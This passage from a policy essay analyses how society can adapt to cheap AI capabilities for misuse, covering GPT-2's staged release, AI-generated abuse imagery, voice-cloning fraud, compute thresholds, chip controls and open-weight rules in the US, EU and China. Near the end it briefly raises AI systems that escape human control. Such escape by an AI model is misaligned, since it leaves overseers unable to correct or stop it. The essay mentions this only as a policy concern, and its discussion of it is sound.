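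In SaferAI's loss formula, avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, and remedy lowers the damage from each success. If each measure halves the quantity it targets, the expected damage falls to an eighth. But if cheaper AI also makes attempts ten times as common, the expected damage is 25% higher than before. Adaptation therefore has to keep pace with the growth in attempts. Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate how well any of their suggested measures would work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

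To keep adapting, a society has to repeatedly identify and forecast risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators for measuring that capacity, which a government could use to find its weak points before an attacker does.

Even noticing the harm can take years, because AI's part in a crime is often hidden. According to the news site PPC Land, the FBI's first separate figures on AI-related fraud were for 2025, the third year after ChatGPT's launch. Responding can take even longer, because it requires money, staff and agreement between organisations that may disagree about the danger.

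### Two speeds

The outcome depends on how fast a capability spreads and how fast protection reaches the people exposed to it. Suppose an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed one after six months, and protecting everyone takes three years of steady work. The table compares different start times for that work. Its last column sums the monthly unprotected share of the population after the open model arrives, so a total of 12 is equivalent to a year with nobody protected.

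| When work begins | Share protected when the open model arrives | Time until everyone is protected | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the open model arrives | None | 36 months | 18 |
| When the closed model first shows the capability | 17% | 30 months | 12.5 |
| One year before the closed model | 50% | 18 months | 4.5 |
| Two and a half years before the closed model | Everyone | None | 0 |

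If work on protection starts when the capability first appears, most people are still unprotected when it spreads. Starting a year earlier cuts the total exposure by almost two-thirds. Holding the model back for another six months would have the same effect as starting six months earlier, but only if people were already working on the protection. The table may overstate the benefit of partial protection, because attackers can concentrate on whoever remains unprotected.

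Few governments will spend money on a danger two and a half years before anyone has shown that it is real, but they can pay for measures that don't depend on an exact forecast. Toner suggests plans for economy-wide recovery from major cyberattacks, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, all of which would be useful whichever model an attacker used. Toner concedes that the adaptation buffer may be too short, or the changes too hard, to prevent enormous damage.

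The three-year figure is only an example, and the actual time depends on who has to act. An email provider can install a better filter for hundreds of millions of people at once. Teaching the same people to check a suspicious phone call means reaching each household separately, then reminding them when the scam changes.

### GPT-2 and the flood of fake text

The best-known attempt to give society time to adapt was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing (*Better language models and their implications*). It released a much smaller version instead, followed by two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November.

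Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months were meant to give researchers time to study each version before a stronger one came out, and the public time to get used to trusting written text a little less. OpenAI also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse who showed little technical understanding, but none writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from low-skilled actors was less immediate than they had thought, but cautioned that they could not observe states or sophisticated criminals well.

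Other findings suggested that the last step, to the full GPT-2 model, was small. When researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 of the version half its size. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts, only about 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written.

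The restriction was already failing by then. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and other developers had released larger ones. GPT-2 later became cheap to reproduce, and no one now regards it as a threat to democracy. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), puts the original training cost at about $43,000 and the cost of matching its performance in January 2026 at about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

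The harm feared from GPT-2 may never have been likely, so its absence may not show that society adapted. The model often needed several tries to produce a good sample, and even on familiar subjects only about half its samples were reasonable. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI justified the full release by citing the lack of observed misuse and the small gain in the text's credibility, and gave no evidence that readers had become more sceptical.

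GPT-2 may also look harmless only because far better models are available. A propagandist in 2026 has no reason to use it, so the lack of GPT-2 propaganda is not evidence of how well readers or platforms cope with machine-written text. To find out, researchers would have to measure the effect of propaganda from all models together. The same mistake is possible with any cheap model, because people who would misuse it can switch to a newer one.

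Stronger models can also make older ones less dangerous by helping defenders. Toner thinks this partly works in some cases, and considers it one part of using the buffer.

If people are adapting to a capability, attempts to misuse it continue or increase while the harm from each attempt falls. This pattern distinguishes adaptation from a false alarm. OpenAI saw hardly any attempts to misuse GPT-2, so there was little for society to adapt to.

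### Fabricated sexual images and cloned voices

Image generators became widely available with much less preparation. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion by offering it only as a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues listed sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material among the harms that open-weight models had already caused.

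Measured harm has grown since then. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 13 realistic AI videos of abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). The total for images and videos together rose only 14%, to 8,029 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). If the two counts cover the same material, analysts found about a third fewer AI still images in 2025 than in 2024. Offenders may have moved to video as the tools improved, or analysts may have searched in different places.

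Reports from victims are better evidence of harm because they don't depend on where analysts search. Under-18s in the UK can use Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* records 397 reports in 2025 that included images the child believed someone had faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026, about twice the monthly rate of 2025. Children could first mark an image as fake in 2025, so growing awareness of the option may explain some of the increase.

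Raw counts can be misleading, as American figures show. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But NCMEC says that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which concerned possible abuse images in training data, came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that investigators could act on. The remaining 400,000 or so are still about six times the 2024 total. NCMEC reports elsewhere that more than 182,000 of these involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate abuse material. Its breakdown lists only about 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing it, so most of the 182,000 were probably attempts. Some of the growth also reflects companies getting better at noticing and reporting what their users do.

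Even allowing for these problems, attempts and harm seem to have risen together, which is the opposite of what adaptation would produce. Lower prices are probably not the only cause, because the tools also became better and easier to use. Private copies of image models have no working safeguards, and an offender needs only a photograph of the victim.

Public scepticism, which OpenAI hoped would limit the harm from fake text, does little to protect victims of fake images, because classmates may know that an image is fake and still use it to humiliate someone. Removing the image limits how far it spreads, but people may keep copies, and a victim can't change their face.

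Cloned voices are easier to guard against. In a "distress" scam, a criminal imitates a relative who claims to need money urgently. Victims reported losing more than $5 million this way in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Businesses also lost over $30 million to email fraud that involved AI, some of it with cloned voices. The FBI has only one year of separate figures, so its count can't show how fast these losses are growing. The count also leaves out victims who never realised the voice was artificial.

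A family can protect itself against voice cloning by calling back the relative who seems to be calling, using a known number, and a company can require the same check before it pays a large invoice. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* describes a tension in resilience between preserving an existing system and replacing it. Banks face this choice with voice cloning. A bank can keep accepting voices as proof of identity and train staff to hear the faults in fakes, but the training will lose its value as the fakes improve. It can instead stop accepting voices as proof, which works however good the fakes become.

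### Ordinary fraud and spam

Spam is the clearest case of successful adaptation. Sending a million emails has been cheap for decades, but most unwanted messages never reach an inbox because large email providers filter them for all their users. Many filters check the sender's record and the links as well as the wording, so they can still block a better-written message. Defences against spam already existed in 2019, when OpenAI feared that AI would multiply it.

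Fraud has not faded in the same way. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 26% in a year, PPC Land reports. The FBI's figures for phishing and related impersonation are especially interesting:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Reported losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Average loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |

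Complaints fell by 36% over two years while losses rose more than elevenfold. Better filters may have stopped many crude messages while criminals earned more from those that got through. People may have stopped reporting messages that hadn't cost them any money, or the FBI may have sorted complaints differently. Whatever the reason, the number of complaints would be a bad measure of whether society was adapting, because losses grew even as it fell.

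AI's part in the losses is uncertain. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the total. For investment fraud the share was about 7%, or $632 million of $8.6 billion. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes the low share to most victims being unable to recognise AI's role. That may be partly right, but the share would also be low if most fraudsters still worked without AI. The romance scam compounds, for instance, still used AI only to assist their workers as late as 2025. The rise in fraud therefore doesn't measure the harm from cheap models, but it does show that a type of crime may not fade even after decades of experience with it.

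The FBI's countermeasures work whether or not a criminal used AI. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the bureau can ask banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In one case, an earlier freeze on a suspicious account led a bank to question and recall a $6 million payment from a city government in Oregon. Bernardi and colleagues would call this a remedy. It depends on the movement of money, so better AI-written messages don't weaken it. But the frozen sum equals only about 3% of all reported losses, because most victims notice too late or pay in ways that are hard to reverse.

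The bureau also tries to reach victims before they lose everything. In 2025 its Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were paying into fake cryptocurrency investments, 78% of whom didn't know it was a scam. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, about $60,000 each. That figure depends on how much more each person would have paid, which nobody can check. The programme is still a promising defence against long scams, because investigators have weeks to step in.

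### Which hazards fade and which persist

In these cases, how alarming a capability seemed at first was a poor guide to the harm that followed. A better guide is whether the target can change, how much the change would cost, and how many people have to agree to it. The table also applies this test to hazards from earlier sections. The last column gives judgements, because measured trends exist for only a few of the hazards.

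| Hazard | What would have to change | Likely course |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and crude phishing | Filters at a few large email providers | Fades |
| Cloned voices used to authorise payments | The rule for confirming a payment | Fades where organisations change the rule |
| Flaws in browsers and phones | Software that updates automatically | Each flaw fades, but new ones appear |
| Flaws in old medical or industrial equipment | The equipment itself | Persists for years |
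| Identification of anonymous writers | Old posts that others have already copied | Persists |
| Fabricated sexual images | The victim's face, or other people's behaviour | Persists |
| A new pathogen | Human immunity | Persists at least until a vaccine reaches people |

A hazard can persist even when the target is easy to change. The attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026, for example, exploited familiar weaknesses. The same hazard may therefore remain for a town council after it has faded for a bank.

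Stronger models make some old capabilities obsolete but not others. A hacking tool loses its value once defenders have repaired every flaw it can find. But correct instructions for making a pathogen still work after a better model comes out, and an old image generator can still produce a humiliating picture. For these hazards, each fall in price adds potential attackers without automatically improving defenses.

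People can still reduce a persistent hazard by acting at another stage. DNA screening doesn't change human immunity, but it makes a pathogen harder to build, and a credible threat of prosecution may deter some people from fabricating images. Fast removal of images or spare hospital capacity can limit the damage when these measures fail. Biological countermeasures take years, so work on them needs to start earliest.

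Adaptation also depends on how much a society can learn from its first mistakes. Email providers improved their filters by studying billions of unwanted messages, each of which did little damage. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may be permanent if they go unchecked even briefly. An engineered epidemic could kill a great many people before anyone learned what to do differently, so waiting for evidence of harm, which is reasonable with spam, would be disastrous.

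## What policy can control, and for how long

To act before harm appears, a government needs something it can measure in advance. Several rules use the number of computing operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". Developers know this number before training begins, and officials can check it against records of computing use. But the danger depends on what the model can do, which the number of operations doesn't measure directly.

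### Why computing thresholds lose their hold

Suppose a model first becomes able to help with some dangerous task after 10^26 operations of training, and a law covers every model at or above that level. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can build an equally capable model with

10^26 ÷ g^t

operations. Earlier research put g at about 3. The table uses that figure and assumes that the first model cost $100 million to train and that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year.

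| Years after the first model | Operations needed | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $22 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.1 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $56,000 |

Within a year, a developer can build a model with the dangerous capability using a third of the law's computation threshold. The law then no longer controls that capability, though it remains useful for regulating frontier models because it still applies to the largest new ones.

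Legislators could lower the threshold, but a tenfold cut would restore coverage for only about two years. If the computation required fell 16-fold a year, as one analysis of recent models estimated, the same cut would last ten months. Each cut also brings more developers under the law. After three years, the capability costs about 1/89 as much. If the number of developers able to pay is inversely proportional to the price, the law must cover 89 times as many of them. If the number grows much more slowly, with α at 0.3 in the earlier formula, it must cover about four times as many. Most of them would be building harmless models, because the threshold is based on the number of operations, regardless of a model's purpose.

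Even a falling threshold would miss some dangerous models. Specialised biology tools need relatively little computation, and a general model can improve after training if its users let it compute for longer on each request. The EU's law partly addresses this by allowing the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and to change the threshold itself. Designation means the rules don't have to cover every small developer, but someone must first test the model and notice the danger.

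### When low-budget models catch up

Controls on computing power could weaken further if spending much more on training no longer gives developers a large advantage. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, describes work by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson on "meek" models, which developers train with modest resources. The researchers compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. The gap between the two developers' models in loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, first widened and then narrowed.

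A simplified version of the scaling laws they used shows why:

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

Here C is effective computation, which counts better methods as well as more operations, A and b are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of computation can get below. The leader's advantage can never exceed the modest model's distance from that floor, and this distance shrinks as chips and methods improve. According to the brief, effective computation doubles about every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. If b is 0.15, the distance shrinks by about 14% a year and falls to about a fifth of its starting value after ten years, however much the leader spends.

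The researchers conclude that regulating large companies can work while those companies are well ahead, and that the companies can use this time to design safety procedures. Once their lead narrows, governments may also need to regulate data, algorithms and new research. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because it could mean restricting what scientists publish.

Models with similar loss can still differ widely in a particular skill. The researchers acknowledge that leaders might stay ahead in adversarial contests, where small differences matter, and hacking a defended network is one. New training methods or machine-generated data could also break the pattern. If the researchers are right, though, the case for giving defenders early access to frontier models is also weaker, because it depends on those models being much better than the ones attackers have.

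### Lasting nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and their recipient. Owners with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still in place. New firmware could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and switch it off in a forbidden country.

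The plan also calls for better protection of model weights and stronger safeguards in AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep weights from terrorists and rogue employees, but think keeping them from a superpower is implausible. They argue that publishing the weights of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than a state to use such weapons. They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

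Toner's objection, that nobody can track the hardware once a capability becomes cheap, already applies to hacking. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips fit in a single server and have more than enough memory for GLM-5.3. To keep such models from criminals, a register would have to track individual servers worldwide and everyone who rents one. For the proposed ban on virologist-level models, governments would have to agree on which kind of evidence counts. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level on a written test by April 2025, about a month after the proposal appeared, yet models of its generation gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory.

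Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that controls need not be perfect. They present the firmware, for instance, as a way to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain. In biology, even an imperfect control could prevent many deaths. GovAI's central estimate is that keeping an AI that helps novices make a dangerous virus out of circulation for one year would avoid 12,000 expected deaths, whether or not anyone used the year to prepare. That is a good argument for delay, but it doesn't show that controls can last indefinitely.

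### Short delays to build defences

Toner treats delay as time to get other work done. Besides emergency plans and stockpiles, Toner suggests a large programme to help operators of essential services rework their security. Toner also suggests incentives to build the newest AI into widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalent models, and thinks security features in chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

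The time may be too short to prepare. The lag in hacking is four to seven months, and by November 2026 open-source maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic or political turmoil. One reply is that permanent controls would suffer from the same shortage of time. If a control fails after six months and nobody has prepared, it has delayed the threat but left the public unprotected. Toner's argument also covers only deliberate misuse. Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, and suspects that this is the real worry of some people who call for strict nonproliferation.

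### Resilience without extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They call a government measure more extraordinary the more it

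- restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated,
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

The US export order of June 2026 fits all three descriptions. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Kapoor and Narayanan are much more comfortable with voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders more time.

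Kapoor and Narayanan mainly fear that controls will escalate. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They compare this with the US government's attempt to control encryption, when officials restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a policy that relies on one chokepoint is brittle, because a single discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it.

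They would rather pay people to find flaws in more kinds of software, use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and tighten controls on dangerous biological materials. They cite automated testing tools as a precedent. For years, these tools have found software flaws faster than people can, and they became part of ordinary defence even though anyone could download them.

The comparison with encryption is weak, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that builds exploits helps attackers as much as defenders. A more serious objection to relying on resilience is that governments may not deliver it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say it gets so little money because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of these. They reply that governments will need these abilities for every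 future technology, and that neglecting them makes the damage worse when access controls fail. That is a good reason for governments to develop these abilities, but a country can't count on defences that its government has repeatedly failed to build.

In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they favour a broad mix of defences. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and say that resilience, the most neglected defence, "must become central". The essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its plans, so it adds little evidence about which measures work.

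### An agreement between great powers

Rival states have cooperated before to keep weapons from others. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because theft would have endangered both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could likewise decide to guard its AI chips out of self-interest. Chan, writing in a collection by American and Chinese scholars, proposes that the two countries agree on common safeguards, share information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up an emergency hotline. The hotline could help if a criminal group attacked one country and made it look like the work of the other's government.

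It is hard to check that the other side keeps its word. In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories are much less conspicuous than nuclear facilities, and that states have never managed to agree on inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons. Zheng Lefeng adds that attackers can turn to whichever country has the weakest rules, so an agreement between two countries would not be enough. The first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantial. Qi Haotian questions whether broad restrictions would be fair, since they could leave poorer countries further behind.

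Supporters of a bilateral agreement can argue that some cooperation needs no inspections. A government that receives the name of a suspected attacker can investigate on its own, and each country has its own reasons to stop criminals from using its models. Zheng therefore sees such an agreement as a first step towards rules that more countries accept. But sharing names and opening a hotline would not stop a company from publishing model weights. To prevent that, both governments would have to restrict an industry they are trying to promote.

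### Where the positions part

Supporters of all four positions mostly accept safeguards, stricter control of biological materials and at least a short delay for the most dangerous models. Much of their disagreement is about how fast capabilities spread. Lasting controls make sense if others need many years to catch up. For hacking, the measured lag is much closer to Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months at most. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biological weapons.

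They also differ over whether defence can keep up. Firefox's developers repaired hundreds of flaws in weeks, which supports the optimists, but volunteer projects and hospitals have moved far more slowly. The optimists' case is harder to make in biology, where Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible (*The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

The harm from a single failure matters as much as its probability. A society can tolerate a policy that fails to stop some break-ins, but perhaps not one that fails to stop an engineered epidemic. People who worry mostly about epidemics are therefore more willing to accept burdensome restrictions, even if they are only temporary.

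The last dispute is about how much surveillance is acceptable. Inspecting the largest data centres affects a few dozen companies that already keep detailed records. Tracking single servers would affect universities, clinics and hobbyists, and monitoring what people run on them would be even more intrusive. Supporters of chip controls seldom say how far they would extend surveillance as dangerous capabilities require less hardware, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right to demand an answer.

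### What US, EU and Chinese rules say about open weights

None of these three governments has a general ban on publishing the weights of a capable model. The voluntary American review framework exempts US companies' open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption.

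The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it remained unclear which models the framework covers.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that do pose systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't ban publishing these models, and some of these duties make little sense once people have downloaded copies.

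China has supported open models while keeping the option of restricting them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and, separately, for security and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports immediately.

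The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws. According to the ministry in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue Revision* (2026), such tools could endanger everyone if non-state actors obtained them, a danger that also worries American officials. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, and companies that want to publish AI technology would get a licence almost automatically. According to Xie and Huang's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Catalogue Revision in Detail* (2026), selling access to a restricted model from China would not count as an export.

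*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced the first approvals within a week, saying that both companies had registered and could publish their models. The account also said that the rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data". In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them. It is hard to see how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to a general model like GLM-5.3, which builds exploits with the same skills it uses for ordinary programming.

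Another weakness of both the American and Chinese rules is that they tie controls to whatever is most advanced at the time. Under the US framework, hacking skills that count as state-of-the-art this year may not count next year. China's draft targets top-ranked models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), and the ministry says it will drop technology from the list once it is no longer advanced. This approach makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a capability can remain dangerous long after it stops being advanced, especially in biology.

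### How long each instrument lasts

The table lists the main policy instruments roughly in order of how long each can limit misuse of a fixed capability, from shortest to longest.

| Instrument | Who must comply | How long it limits a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier developers | A few large companies | Until a developer outside the rules matches them; months for hacking |
| Review before weights are released | Developers within the law's reach | Until someone else publishes an equal model |
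| Chip export controls | Chip makers, sellers and large buyers | Perhaps years if an attacker needs a large cluster; hardly at all if one server is enough |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Companies that rent out servers | Until the model runs on hardware that attackers own |
| Repair funding and mandates | Makers and owners of vulnerable systems | As long as the repairs hold, though new flaws need new work |
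| Controls on physical materials | Suppliers of DNA, pathogens and equipment | As long as an attack needs those materials |

Rules for frontier developers are still worthwhile, even though they become less effective over time. They can require a company to report a dangerous capability when it first appears, which gives everyone else time to prepare. Developers abroad can ignore a country's pre-release review, so the review protects most when that country's companies are well ahead.

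Export controls work better on chips than on published models, because chips are physical objects and model files are easy to copy. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a government may have no remedy once chips have left the country, so it must still act early.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. Such checks are better suited to detecting large training runs than misuse, because renting thousands of chips for months is easy to notice, while a person misusing a model on one server rented for an afternoon looks like any other customer.

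The two most durable kinds of policy, protecting targets and controlling materials, are slow to set up. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to repair flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The EU adopted it in October 2024, but most of its duties apply only from December 2027. In those three years, open-weight models could catch up several times with the hacking abilities of the most advanced models.

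### When to start preparing

Mythos Preview was a comparatively easy case to prepare for. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks of early access might have been enough for some software makers. Work on defences that take longer to build, such as those against pathogens, may have to start before any model shows the capability they guard against.

Governments therefore need an earlier trigger, such as a forecast, a rising test score or a weaker model's partial success, but any of these can mislead. A government that relied on the forecast that AI would not match a team of virologists until after 2030 would have been at least five years late. A trigger based on the virology test itself would have gone off in April 2025, and the laboratory trial suggests that may have been too early.

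A false alarm matters more when the response is expensive. Preparing for a capability is worthwhile if the probability that it arrives is above C ÷ B, where C is the cost of preparing and B is the value of the harm this would prevent if the capability arrived. A $1 billion programme that would prevent $20 billion of harm is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, even though it could be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. If the response costs $10 billion because it also takes useful models away from the public, the probability must be above 50%. So a high test score is enough reason to improve DNA screening, which would be useful anyway, but a long ban on a model needs stronger evidence.

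Publishing weights calls for more caution than this calculation suggests, because a developer can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release. A developer could hold back the weights while researchers run a trial with novices, then publish them if the results are reassuring. The 2025 trial ran for eight weeks, not counting preparation and analysis, so the delay would probably last several months. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI, the US testing centre, to develop tests for open models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. Without such tests, they argue, frightened officials may see a ban as their only choice.

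False alarms also reduce trust. Between April and the end of June 2026, the US administration considered strict controls, settled on voluntary review, blocked models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and then relented. Security professionals who saw the June order as a mistake may be slower to support the next one. Developers could also become more secretive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company that finds dangerous biological skills in its next model might hesitate to tell the government if it can't predict the reaction. Published triggers, each with a known response, would make early reporting safer, but companies can't rely on a framework that the government keeps secret.
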